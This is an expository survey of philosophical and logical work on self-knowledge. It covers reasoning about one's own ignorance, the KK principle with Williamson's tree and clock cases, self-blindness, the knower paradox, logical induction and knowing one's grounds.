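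Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, proposes that a machine state such premises openly. His household robot is asked whether anyone rang while the owner was out. It reasons that it hears the phone whenever it is awake and within earshot, that it remembers calls for at least several days, that it was awake and within earshot all afternoon according to its log, and that it remembers no call. It concludes that no one rang. If this is wrong, the owner can find the faulty premise. The robot uses a good deal of self-access, but most of it concerns its hearing, its memory and where it has been.

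The other premise, "I know of no brother", can also be false. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) defends such inferences by relying on an "All I Know" assumption like Levesque's. Without it, a list of someone's beliefs leaves open that they believe much more, including that they have a brother. The paper also notes that Moore's definition permits beliefs that support themselves. For example, a high jumper's only relevant belief might be that if she believes she will clear the bar, she will. Moore's definition allows her either to believe that she will clear it or not to, so her initial belief does not settle whether she should report ignorance.

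Even a reasoner whose information settles a question may not have worked out the answer yet. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) built a program that reasons in numbered steps. Scanning its beliefs takes time, so at any step the program can establish at most that it did not know something one step earlier. Its version of Moore's rule is "if I didn't know a moment ago that I have a brother, I have none". They ran the program on three cases.

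In the simplest case, the program has no information implying that it has a brother. One step later it notes that it did not know of one, and a step after that it concludes that it has none. In the second case, it believes from the outset that it has a brother, so Moore's rule never applies. In the third, it starts with two beliefs that together imply that it has a brother, for instance that its parents have two sons and that if they do, it has a brother, but it hasn't yet combined them. At the next step it deduces that it has a brother and also notes, correctly, that it did not know this one step earlier. Moore's rule then yields the conclusion that it has no brother, and the program detects the contradiction and drops both conclusions. It can deduce again from its initial beliefs that it has a brother, but not that it has none, because its record of not knowing is now too old for the rule.

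The program recovers from its mistaken conclusion because it records when it did not know something. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that they have shown this only in a very limited setting, and that rewording the rule slightly brings the mistake back.

### Why ignorance can be harder to prove than knowledge

In the card example, a machine can easily check every case, because two statements have only four combinations of true and false. First-order logic adds "all" and "some", which allow statements about unlimited numbers of objects, so in general no finite table covers every case.

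A proof in first-order logic is a finite series of steps that a machine can check. A machine can therefore generate possible proofs one after another, and if its information implies the answer, it will eventually find a proof. If there is no proof, the search may run for ever, and it may never be distinguishable from a search that is about to succeed. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no method can decide in every case whether a proof exists. Perlis, in *Autocircumscription*, applies this result to a reasoner that wants to know its own limits. The statements that follow from its information are "semi-decidable", meaning that a search will eventually confirm each of them, but no search is guaranteed to identify every statement that does *not* follow. Establishing ignorance is harder than establishing that an answer is within reach because it requires ruling out every possible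 proof instead of finding one.

McCarthy describes a further obstacle. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that shows that some sentence does not follow from its memory has also shown that its memory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore settles for *relative* consistency, where the robot proves only that *if* its memory is consistent, the phone number does not follow from it. This seems a small concession, since an inconsistent memory would be a more serious problem for the robot than not knowing a phone number.

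Perlis turns the idea into a method for showing that a statement does not follow from what one knows. The reasoner needs to find only one interpretation on which everything it knows is true and the statement is false. For example, the card player can imagine that Jane holds the ace of hearts and not the ace of spades. This is consistent with everything the player knows, so "Jane holds the ace of spades" does not follow. The undecidability result implies that no procedure will find such an interpretation whenever one exists, and Perlis claims only that the method covers many cases that matter for everyday reasoning. This is probably all that McCarthy's robot needs, since it can be easy to recognise that one has no idea of a stranger's phone number even without a general test for ignorance.

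The psychologist Allan Collins found that people have many ways of showing that they don't know something, some of which involve reasoning about the limits of their own memory and their ways of gathering information (cited in Konolige 1982, *Circumscriptive Ignorance*).

### Two shortcuts and their errors

A common shortcut is to treat the database as complete and count whatever it doesn't imply as false. This works for a railway timetable because the company intends to list every train, so if none is listed at 9.15, none runs. It fails for the card player, whose information implies neither s nor h. Counting both as false contradicts "s or h", which the player knows. Perlis uses an example of the same form to argue that recording that one hasn't concluded something should be separate from denying it. Schubert calls the shortcut "extremely hazardous" because it hides the assumption that the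 reasoner would have heard about anything that happened. For example, a robot that relies on it will report that nobody called if it was out of earshot when the phone rang.

Levesque's "this is all I know" also treats the database as complete, but as a record of what the reasoner knows rather than of what is true. It therefore yields "I don't know whether anyone called" where the shortcut yields "nobody called".

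The other shortcut is to stop searching after a while. Schubert proposes that a robot should have a question-answering process that always finishes, and should conclude that it knows something if the process returns "yes" and that it doesn't if the process returns "no". The process may do a fair amount of work. Most people would say they already believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome, even if they have to work it out, but they wouldn't say they already believe that 4567 is prime. Schubert's robot, asked whether 76543 is prime, replies that it doesn't immediately know, thinks for a moment and then answers that it is.

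The robot's first reply was true only as a report of what it could produce at once. It would have been wrong to conclude that its memory could not settle the question. McCarthy's robot tries to reach that stronger conclusion before it looks elsewhere, but it often doesn't need to, since looking up a number may be quicker than finishing the search. On Schubert's scheme, "I don't know" adds little to Ben's silence. A reasoner detects its ignorance when the search fails, and representing that result lets it use the result for other purposes, such as telling someone or planning what to do next.

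### Mistaking a false belief for knowledge

These methods help a reasoner that has no answer, but not one that trusts a wrong answer. Let p be "Reed married in 1742". Suppose that David believes p and believes that he knows p, but his register was a faulty copy and Reed married in 1745.

1. p is false.
2. Nobody can know a falsehood, so David doesn't know p.
3. By negative introspection, David knows that he doesn't know p.
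4. People believe what they know, so David believes that he doesn't know p.
5. But David also believes that he *does* know p, so he contradicts himself.

David has made an ordinary mistake about a date, and there is no reason to think he contradicts himself. If his beliefs are consistent, step 3 must be wrong, and negative introspection fails. A defender of the principle could insist that David has contradictory beliefs he hasn't noticed, but then careful reflection ought to reveal the contradiction. David could reflect all day without finding one, and he needs to see the real register to discover his mistake.

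Reichgelt's survey explains how the standard logic of knowledge avoids this result. The logic assumes that the reasoner knows exactly what it knows and doesn't know, and that everything it believes is true, so a case like David's can't arise. That may suit a database whose designer vouches for every entry. Reichgelt's logic of *belief* drops the assumption of truth and uses a different introspection principle, that someone who doesn't believe p believes that they don't believe it. David's case doesn't contradict this principle, because he is right about what he believes. Some of the reasoning that people study with these logics needs neither kind of introspection. In the muddy children puzzle, children work out whether they have mud on their own foreheads from what the others can see and do. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* derives a key step of the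 children's reasoning without assuming that anyone can introspect.

Better introspection wouldn't help David, because from the inside his state may be just like that of someone who has read the right register. Knowledge of the subject would expose his error, as with Socrates and the doctors. Introspection could be expected to deliver at most a weaker principle, that anyone who has *no belief* that p knows that they don't know that p. Clara easily satisfies this principle, since she has no belief about the date.

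### Questions a reasoner cannot pose

Even the weaker principle fails for people who lack the necessary concepts. It implies that Friedman's cavemen knew that they didn't know the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. But to know that, they would have had to understand what they were ignorant of. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis write in a footnote, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it." Their program reports ignorance only of statements that already occur within its beliefs. This also keeps its task finite, since any reasoner is ignorant of infinitely many statements.

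Logics based on possible situations tend to hide this failure. "The collider will find the boson or it won't" is true in every situation, so in these logics the cavemen know it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) avoids this by making ignorance depend on whether the reasoner grasps what a statement is about. A caveman could then have different attitudes towards "it is raining" and "it is raining, and the collider will find the boson or it won't", although the two are true in the same situations.

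Someone can also be ignorant of their ignorance without lacking any concept. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, built a mathematical model that allows for such people. Imagine a man who notices the phone when it rings but pays no attention to silence. On an afternoon with no calls, he doesn't know that anyone has rung. But he hasn't ruled out that someone has, and if someone had, he would know it. So he hasn't ruled out that he knows of a call, which means he doesn't know that he doesn't know. If he had noticed that he remembered no call, he could have concluded by Moore's inference that nobody had rung.

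*Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025) discusses the philosopher Kit Fine's results about Rumsfeld ignorance, which he named after Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns". A person is Rumsfeld ignorant about a question when they don't know the answer and don't know that they don't know it. Fine showed that nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant about a particular question. Anyone who knew this would know that they didn't know the answer, but Rumsfeld ignorance requires that they not know that. A person can still know that there must be some questions about which they are Rumsfeld ignorant, and a friend may be able to name one, but the person can't identify an example while it remains one.

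Another of Fine's results is that anyone who doesn't know *whether* they are ignorant about a question is ignorant about it. If they knew the answer, they would know that they knew it, and so would know that they were not ignorant. The argument relies on positive introspection. If David still knows the date after forgetting a sound register, he is a counterexample, since he can't tell whether he is ignorant of it.

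## Whether a reasoner that knows can tell that it knows

Positive introspection is the principle that if someone knows something, they know that they know it. Many philosophers call it the KK principle because in symbols it is Kp implies KKp. If it is true, anyone who knows something also has self-access, at least if they have the concept of knowledge. David, who has forgotten the register, is a counterexample only if he still knows the date.

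### Hintikka's strong sense of knowing

Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish logician whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) shaped the modern logic of knowledge, defended the principle for a demanding kind of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Knowing p, in the strong sense, takes conclusive evidence, which is evidence so good that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p.
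2. Suppose someone's evidence leaves open that she doesn't know p. Then further inquiry could reveal that she doesn't.
3. That discovery would give her a reason to stop believing p.
4. So her evidence wasn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence must rule out that she doesn't know.

Step 3 relies on the rule that people shouldn't believe what they don't know, which seems too strict. A woman who learns that she doesn't *know* her train will be on time may still reasonably believe that it will. The argument also covers very little of what people ordinarily call knowledge. Hendricks and Symons explain in *Where's the Bridge?* (2006) that Hintikka meant his axioms to describe a strong form of rationality, in which someone who claims to know something implies that no further information would change her mind. Hintikka himself saw a drawback, because evidence that makes further inquiry pointless also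 ends discussion.

For everyday knowledge, the principle appeals most to *internalists*, who think that people can find out by reflection alone whether their grounds are good enough. *Externalists* think that what turns a true belief into knowledge may be something the believer is unaware of. A belief might be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know what the process was. On this view, David can know the date from a reliable memory even if he thinks he is guessing.

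Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, mentions a similar case. An examinee answers questions about English history correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten that he ever had lessons. Williamson thinks the examinee may well know the answers, but he accepts that internalists can deny it. He therefore prefers arguments that don't depend on judgements about such cases.

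### The distant tree

Williamson's best-known argument is in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can see that it isn't 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he can't judge its height to the nearest inch. In *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* (2008), Sharon and Spectre separate the argument's premises.

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall |
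| Margin for error | For every whole number i, Magoo knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't i inches tall |
| Closure | Magoo knows whatever follows logically from what he knows |
| Factivity | Nobody can know a falsehood |
| Positive introspection | If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it |

The margin premise rests on Magoo's eyesight. Anyone who could see that a 666-inch tree was not 665 inches tall would have much better eyes than he has, and he is well aware of this. The argument then runs:

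1. Magoo knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall (starting point).
2. He knows that he knows this (positive introspection).
3. He knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 0 inches tall (margin for error).
4. So he knows that the tree isn't 1 inch tall (closure, from 2 and 3).
5. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on. After 666 rounds, he knows that the tree isn't 666 inches tall.

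But the tree *is* 666 inches tall, so by factivity he can't know that it isn't. At least one premise is false, and Williamson argues that it is positive introspection. Without that premise the argument fails, since Magoo can know that the tree isn't a certain height without knowing that he knows.

Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* gives a simpler version, which makes it easier to see how someone can know something without knowing that they know it. Suppose Magoo needs a margin of 5 inches. If a tree is 100 inches tall, the most he can know is that it is at least 95 inches tall. He couldn't know this about any shorter tree, so to know that he knows it, he would have to know that the tree is at least 100 inches tall, which would require it to be at least 105. Each extra level of knowledge requires another 5 inches of margin, so the most he *knows that he knows* about the 100-inch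 tree is that it is at least 90 inches tall.

Some philosophers find the same fault in the puzzle of the surprise examination. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next term on a day her pupils won't foresee. The pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, since they would be expecting it by the evening before. Once they have ruled out the last day, the same reasoning rules out the day before, and eventually every day of the term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pupils need another layer of knowing that they know for each further day they rule out. This would explain why the reasoning is convincing for the last day or two but has obviously gone wrong by the tenth day back.

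### Replies on behalf of positive introspection

Sharon and Spectre reply that the margin premise is true only of what Magoo knows *by looking*. If he measured a tree and found that it was 101 inches tall, he would know that it wasn't 100. The premise should therefore be that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo doesn't know just by looking that it isn't i. The first round of the argument still works with this premise. But Magoo has learned that the tree isn't 1 inch tall partly by inference, so the premise doesn't apply to that knowledge and there is no second round. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly argues that margins for error apply to what a person learns from an inexact observation, not to her knowledge in general.

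A supporter of Williamson could extend the premise to whatever Magoo works out from what he sees. Sharon and Spectre see no reason to accept the extension, since the case for the premise concerned only his eyesight. By looking, Magoo can rule out heights up to some limit below 666 inches. On Sharon and Spectre's own view, he can then rule out the next inch up by reflecting on the limits of his eyesight. They find this reasonable, but it is strange that Magoo can learn more about the tree's height by considering how badly he sees it.

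Das and Salow's defence starts from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take her address book. She recalls where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows all their addresses. She has moved from "p" to "I know that p" by thinking about her friends rather than about herself. If she does know p, her conclusion is true.

The tree example seems to show that such a conclusion can still be too risky to count as knowledge. Magoo sees a 100-inch tree and concludes that he knows it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have drawn the same conclusion about a 98-inch tree and been wrong, because his belief about its height would have been true but not knowledge. Das and Salow answer that a possible mistake counts against a belief only if both have the same basis. Magoo actually reasons from something he knows, whereas with the 98-inch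 tree he would reason from something he merely believes. If that makes the bases different, the mistake is irrelevant, and Magoo knows that he knows. They argue that anyone who counts the bases as the same will have trouble explaining how ordinary deduction gives people knowledge.

This may rescue the principle, but not in a form that would help a judge. Magoo would be equally confident in front of either tree, and he would have no way to tell which of his two conclusions was knowledge. For the argument for self-access to work, a judge must register whether her position is good enough. On Das and Salow's account, Magoo can know that he knows without being able to detect when he doesn't know.

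### The unmarked clock

Unlike the tree example, Williamson's clock example lets us calculate how badly placed a knower can be to tell that she knows. A woman looks across a room at a dial with a single hand and no marks. The hand points to 4.00. To keep the numbers small, suppose the hand moves in one-minute steps and her eyesight gives her a margin of error of 5 minutes. Then the most she can know is that the time is between 3.55 and 4.05 inclusive, which leaves 11 possible positions.

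Of these positions, 4.00 is the only one at which she would know that the time was between 3.55 and 4.05. If the hand were at 4.01, she could know only that the time was between 3.56 and 4.06, and 4.06 lies outside the interval. Her evidence doesn't favour any of the 11 positions over the others, so the probability on her evidence that she has this knowledge is 1 in 11, although she does have it. In general, with a margin of *h* steps, the probability is 1/(2*h* + 1). If the hand moved in one-second steps and her eyesight stayed the same, *h* would be 300 and the probability 1 in 601. Making the steps finer can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes.

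She does better with vaguer claims. The table gives three that she knows when the hand is at 4.00.

| What she knows about the time | Positions, out of 11, at which she would know it | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Between 3.55 and 4.05 | 1 | 9% |
| Between 3.53 and 4.07 | 5 | 45% |
| Between 3.50 and 4.10 | 11 | 100% |

In the last row she knows that she knows. So people looking at the clock can know that they know a claim, but only when the claim is well within the limit of what they can tell. A cautious judge who answered only when she probably knew would sometimes keep quiet about things she knew.

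Williamson assumes, for simplicity, that a person's evidence is everything she knows and that her margin is fixed. If evidence has its own margin, that margin replaces *h* in the formula, which is otherwise unchanged. He argues that if the margin varies, and is as likely to be smaller than its actual value as larger, the probability that she knows the most exact thing she can know is still at most 1/2. He also extends the result to rational belief, so that it can be rational to believe something even when one's own evidence makes it almost certain that the belief is not rational. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that such arguments do not distinguish random from systematic error, and that an ideal agent would be subject only to random error.

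### Doubters and a possible retreat

In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against positive introspection by considering what people sincerely deny. In their example, Dudley says that he knows he has hands, but denies that he knows that he knows, and so on through a hundred layers, that he has hands. He is sincere, so he believes his denial. Nobody believes what they know to be false, so he does not know that his denial is false. But if positive introspection held and he knew he had hands, he would know that it was false. A defender of the principle must therefore say that Dudley doesn't know he has hands, and must say the same of everyone else who sincerely makes such a denial.

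One possible answer is that Dudley has two sets of beliefs, one for philosophy seminars and one for everyday life. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that even during a seminar, such a doubter can insist that he has hands while citing this as something he lacks hundredfold knowledge of. So he presumably knows some ordinary facts even there, and the principle fails within the seminar set. Their argument succeeds against the unrestricted principle, but it shows only that Dudley's knowledge fails at some layer of the hundred, and a judge who has to tell whether she knows when Reed married needs only the first layer.

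San proves in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that two modest principles together imply both positive and negative introspection in full. The principles, which a defender might retreat to, are that people who know something *could* know that they know it, and that people who don't know something could know that they don't. The proof assumes that only truths are known and that knowledge obeys some fairly standard logical rules. Almost every epistemologist rejects negative introspection, and so must also reject at least one of the modest principles.

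### Whether believers know what they believe

When David trusted a faulty copy of the register, he mistakenly thought that he knew the date, though he was right that he believed it. Knowing that one knows something requires being right about the world as well as about oneself. Knowing what one believes should be easier, and some philosophers argue that any rational person must have this knowledge.

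Sydney Shoemaker's argument concerns a man called George. As lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) describe him, he has normal intelligence, rationality and concepts, but he is *self-blind*. He can find out what he believes only as other people can, for example by watching how he behaves. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the steps:

1. George will recognise that there is something absurd about saying "Reed married in 1742, but I don't believe that he did."
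2. Since he is rational, he will avoid such remarks.
3. He will also recognise that he should answer "Do you believe that Reed married in 1742?" in the same way as "Did Reed marry in 1742?"
4. If he carries on like this, nothing he says or does will give away that he lacks ordinary knowledge of his own beliefs.
5. If George could nevertheless be self-blind, then so could everyone else. That is absurd, so self-blindness is impossible.

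The argument may instead show that nobody needs a special inner view of their own beliefs. If George can pass for normal by answering questions about his beliefs as if they were questions about the world, perhaps normal people do the same. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George might have self-knowledge without introspective awareness.

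The philosopher Alex Byrne, whose work Das and Salow build on, formulates the method as the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p". Anyone who even tries to apply this rule must already believe p, so the conclusion is always true. The matching rule for knowledge can lead to a false conclusion. David, relying on the faulty copy, would have used it to move from "Reed married in 1742" to "I know that he did", and been wrong. This explains why it is much easier to be right about what one believes than about what one knows.

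Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, adds that even if self-blindness is impossible, a belief and the belief that one has it may still be separate. Shoemaker also stipulated that George has the concept of belief, so the argument does not apply to creatures that have beliefs without that concept.

Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, denies that there are any such creatures, at least in his sense of "belief". He argues in three steps:

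1. Anyone who believes p is able to assert p honestly.
2. Anyone who is able to assert p honestly is able to *avow* the belief, which means saying with authority, and without consulting any evidence, that she believes p.
3. Anyone who is able to avow the belief knows that she has it.

Marcus supports the second step by pointing out that assertion is intentional. Suppose someone says "The subway is safe," and when asked whether she believes this, replies, "Oh, do I? I hadn't realised." Her listeners could no longer take her first remark as an assertion. For the third step, he imagines someone who hears that people who believe a certain proposition do well on a dating site. If she can avow that belief, she can sign up *because* she has it, and Marcus holds that nobody can act because of a fact without knowing it.

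The obvious objection is that people act on beliefs they would disavow. Marcus's example is William, an unsuccessful painter whose famous brother Alfred has disappeared. When galleries become interested in William, he believes, deep down, that they only want to find Alfred. But he boasts to his friends that the art world has finally recognised his talent, and flies into a rage at the slightest doubt. Marcus replies that William has the ability to assert the truth honestly, but his dread of losing his new self-respect masks that ability, as a bad headache can keep a good student from passing a logic exam. Marcus treats a repressed belief the same way, as one the patient can avow with a therapist's help.

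Marcus considers implicit bias a tendency rather than a belief, because it makes no sense to ask for someone's reasons for having it. He also concedes that animals and very young children don't have beliefs in his sense. Roush, who treats beliefs as dispositions to act, would count many of these states as beliefs. So part of the disagreement is about which states to call beliefs. Marcus openly restricts his thesis to states for which people can ask one another for reasons.

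William is a problem for the thesis even within that restriction. If Marcus is right, William knows that he believes the galleries are after his brother, but he can't use this knowledge when he decides what to tell his friends or how much to hope for. The self-access a judge needs includes the ability to *use* a view of one's own mind, and a mask can remove that ability for years.

Marcus's thesis also faces Williamson's argument that people can't always tell when they are in a given mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is freezing at dawn, warms up too slowly to notice any change from one millisecond to the next, and is hot by noon. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, or her belief would have been too close to error to be knowledge. If she always knew when she felt cold, then whenever she felt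 cold she would also feel cold a millisecond later, and so she would still feel cold at noon. She doesn't, so at some moment she must feel cold without knowing it.

A belief can fade as gradually as a feeling of cold. Weatherson and Conee have replied, in the case of sensations, that feeling cold simply *is* believing that one feels cold, so the belief can't be mistaken. Marcus could say something similar about belief, because he thinks that believing something and being aware of believing it are a single exercise of one capacity. This reply doesn't work for knowledge, because people often believe that they know things when they don't.

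### The knower paradox

The principles discussed so far concern one statement at a time. People also talk about knowledge in general, as when David says, "I know everything that Anna knows." Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, points out that the logician's K can't express this, because it has to stand in front of a particular sentence. Expressing general claims requires a *predicate*, an expression like "is known" that applies to sentences by name. A reasoner with such a predicate can talk about sentences that contain it.

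In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague, who were studying the surprise examination, discovered that a predicate for knowledge leads to a contradiction. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, also states a simpler theorem that Montague proved in 1963. It uses two principles, that whatever the reasoner knows is true, and that the reasoner knows whatever it can prove. By a technique of Gödel's, any reasoner with enough arithmetic can construct a sentence κ that is provably equivalent to "The reasoner does not know κ." Then:

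1. If the reasoner knows κ, then κ is true, and so the reasoner does not know κ.
2. So the reasoner does not know κ.
3. Line 2 is equivalent to κ, so the reasoner has now proved κ.
4. The reasoner knows whatever it can prove, so it knows κ, which contradicts line 2.

The proof doesn't use positive introspection, so giving that up doesn't help. Kaplan and Montague's original version assumes that the reasoner knows, of each sentence, that if it knows the sentence then the sentence is true. The version also assumes that the reasoner knows whatever follows by arithmetic from what it knows, but not that the reasoner knows whatever it can prove.

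No reasoner can therefore combine a fully general predicate for its own knowledge with all of these principles and ordinary logic. Philosophers disagree about what to give up, though hardly anyone accepts that people can know falsehoods. According to Jerzak, the debate over the original version has mostly been between those who deny that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows and those who deny that it can know, in every case, that what it knows is true. He keeps both principles and changes the logic, giving some sentences, including κ, a value halfway between true and false. Line 2 then fails because a supposition that leads to a contradiction may have this halfway value instead of being false.

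Gorbow keeps ordinary logic and adds a separate predicate for truth. The first principle becomes "whatever an agent knows is true", and the rules for "true" don't allow the step in line 1 from "κ is true" to κ itself. The resulting theory is consistent and still lets agents reason about one another's knowledge in general terms. The older and more common remedy is to use K instead of a predicate, but *Operators in the paradox of the knower* (1993) argues that this doesn't by itself avoid the paradox.

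The paradox rules out a complete theory of one's own knowledge, but it doesn't affect most particular pieces of self-knowledge. David can still claim to know when Reed married, because that claim doesn't involve κ.

### Approximate knowledge of one's own probabilities

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that each day assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it may not yet have proved or disproved, including statements about its own probabilities. They treat these probabilities as prices at which the reasoner will buy and sell bets. Their one condition of rationality is that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out efficiently may make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

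The condition implies approximate self-knowledge, although it doesn't mention it. Suppose that on many days the reasoner gives the statement of the day a probability of 70%, but gives a low probability to "my probability for today's statement is between 60% and 80%". A trader can see the 70%, buy the second statement at a low price, and collect when a calculation confirms it. Repeating this would earn the trader unlimited profits, so a reasoner that satisfies the condition must eventually stop making such mistakes.

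The theorem has its own margin for error. On day *n*, the reasoner gives probability P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) to that day's statement φ*ₙ*. For any two bounds *a* and *b*, if P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) lies between them by more than a small margin δ*ₙ*, the reasoner gives a probability above 1 − ε*ₙ* to the claim that it lies between them. If P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) lies outside them by more than δ*ₙ*, the reasoner gives that claim a probability below ε*ₙ*. Both δ*ₙ* and ε*ₙ* shrink towards zero as *n* grows. The theorem guarantees nothing when P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) is within δ*ₙ* of a bound. It also sets no day by which δ*ₙ* and ε*ₙ* must be small, so the reasoner may still be badly wrong about itself on any particular day.

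This reasoner bets on facts about its own probabilities just as it bets on other mathematical facts. Roush argued that a person can be mistaken about their own beliefs without being exposed to a sure loss. But this reasoner loses money through such mistakes, because it has to offer bets on its own probabilities to traders who can see those probabilities.

The margin also protects the reasoner from a relative of the knower paradox. Consider the sentence "Today the reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 50%." A reasoner that knew its probabilities exactly could not give this sentence any probability. If it gave less than 50%, it would be certain the sentence was true, and should have given 100%. If it gave 50% or more, it would be certain the sentence was false, and should have given 0%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their reasoner's probability for such sentences converges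 to 50%, where it can't tell whether its own probability is below 50%.

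## Whether a knower must be able to cite its grounds

David told the historian the date and said that he knew it *because* he had read it in the register. Knowing how one knows something is a different ability from knowing that one knows it. Many people are sure they know the capital of Mongolia but have no idea where they learned it. If a judge must be able to give grounds as well, self-access has to include awareness of where one's beliefs come from.

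### Having grounds, using them and stating them

A person can have grounds for a belief without basing the belief on them, and can base a belief on grounds without being able to state them. Suppose David has read the register but believes that Reed married in 1742 only because a fortune-teller told him so, and would believe her whatever the register recorded. He has good grounds, but his belief isn't based on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* calls the support he has *propositional* justification and the support he lacks *doxastic* justification. Basing a belief on grounds seems to involve a causal link between the two, which the person may be unable to detect.

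Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, defines a belief's ground as the features of a person's experience or other beliefs that actually guided its formation. If two people see the same dog and both conclude that it is a collie, one may be responding to features distinctive of collies, while the other would take any largish dog for one. They have the same visual experience but different grounds, and the careless one may not realize that he judges dogs this way. A small child can also believe that a kitten is sick because it isn't running around as usual, without any opinion about what counts as evidence of sickness.

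The demand to state one's grounds adds a good deal to this. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, lists the conditions that philosophers have placed on a belief p that rests on another belief q. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. q supports p.
2. The person believes q and is justified in doing so.
3. Her belief that q produces or sustains her belief that p.
4. She is justified in believing that q supports p.
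5. She can cite q as what justifies her belief that p.

Nearly everyone accepts conditions 1 to 3, none of which requires self-access. Alston rejects conditions 4 and 5. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him getting out its chain, but it has no concept of one thing supporting another. A man who unthinkingly but correctly assumes that his local newspaper is reliable can learn the news from it even if he has no justification for the assumption.

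### Sellars and Brandom on answering for what one says

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that even the simplest observations require more than this. Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, considers a man called Jones who tends to say "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal conditions. Other people can use Jones as they would use a thermometer, inferring from his remark that something green is there. Sellars holds that the remark doesn't yet express knowledge, for the following reasons:

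1. To express knowledge, a report must have authority, and the person making it must recognise that authority.
2. The report's authority lies in the fact that one can infer from it that something green is present.
3. So Jones must be able to draw that inference himself, which takes the concept of making such a report and the concept of standard conditions for seeing colours.
4. So Jones must know that his reports of "This is green" are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.

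This looks circular. Jones could learn that his reports are reliable only by noticing, on earlier occasions, that he had said "green" and that the thing was green, and those observations would have required the same general knowledge. Sellars replies that Jones began with only a habit of saying "green" at the right times. He now remembers some of those occasions and can cite them as evidence, although he didn't *know* at the time that the things were green. This removes the circle, but it demands a lot of a knower's memory. Few adults could cite particular occasions on which they correctly called something green, and they may recall only that people seldom corrected them.

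Sellars sets the standard this high because he thinks that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where speakers justify what they say. On this view, Alston's dog reliably expects a walk but doesn't know that it will get one. Part of the disagreement is over the word "knowledge", but Sellars also claims that being answerable for what one says is a different status from being reliable, and this claim doesn't depend on the word.

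Robert Brandom explained what this status involves in *Making It Explicit* (1994). When David asserts that Reed married in 1742, he licenses other people to repeat the claim and draw conclusions from it. He also commits himself to showing, if challenged, that he was entitled to make it. People who repeat the claim can refer challenges back to him. He doesn't have to defend it in advance, because speakers are often entitled to what they say until somebody has a reason to question it. A parrot that squawks "green" at green things isn't asserting anything, because it takes on no such commitment.

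Brandom's account most directly supports the modest claim that responsible assertion needs self-access. He extends the account to belief because he thinks that to have a belief is to hold a position that one could be asked to defend. He allows exceptions. *Spectrum Epistemology* describes what Brandom calls the "Founding Insight of Reliabilism", that a reliably produced belief has some legitimacy even without reasons. A listener who knows that a speaker is reliable can supply the inference from the speaker's remark to the fact. Brandom denies only that a whole community could have beliefs if nobody in it ever gave a reason for anything.

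### The clairvoyant

*Reliabilism* is the externalist view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to it is the case of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour concludes that Norman isn't justified in believing this and doesn't know it, so reliability isn't enough for knowledge.

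In *Reflection On*, Smithies sets out BonJour's reasoning that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that Norman has neglected it. If Norman had reflected, he would have noticed that, as far as he knew, he had no reliable way of finding out where the President was. Hilary Kornblith objects that people form most of their beliefs without reflecting, so this duty would leave them with very little knowledge.

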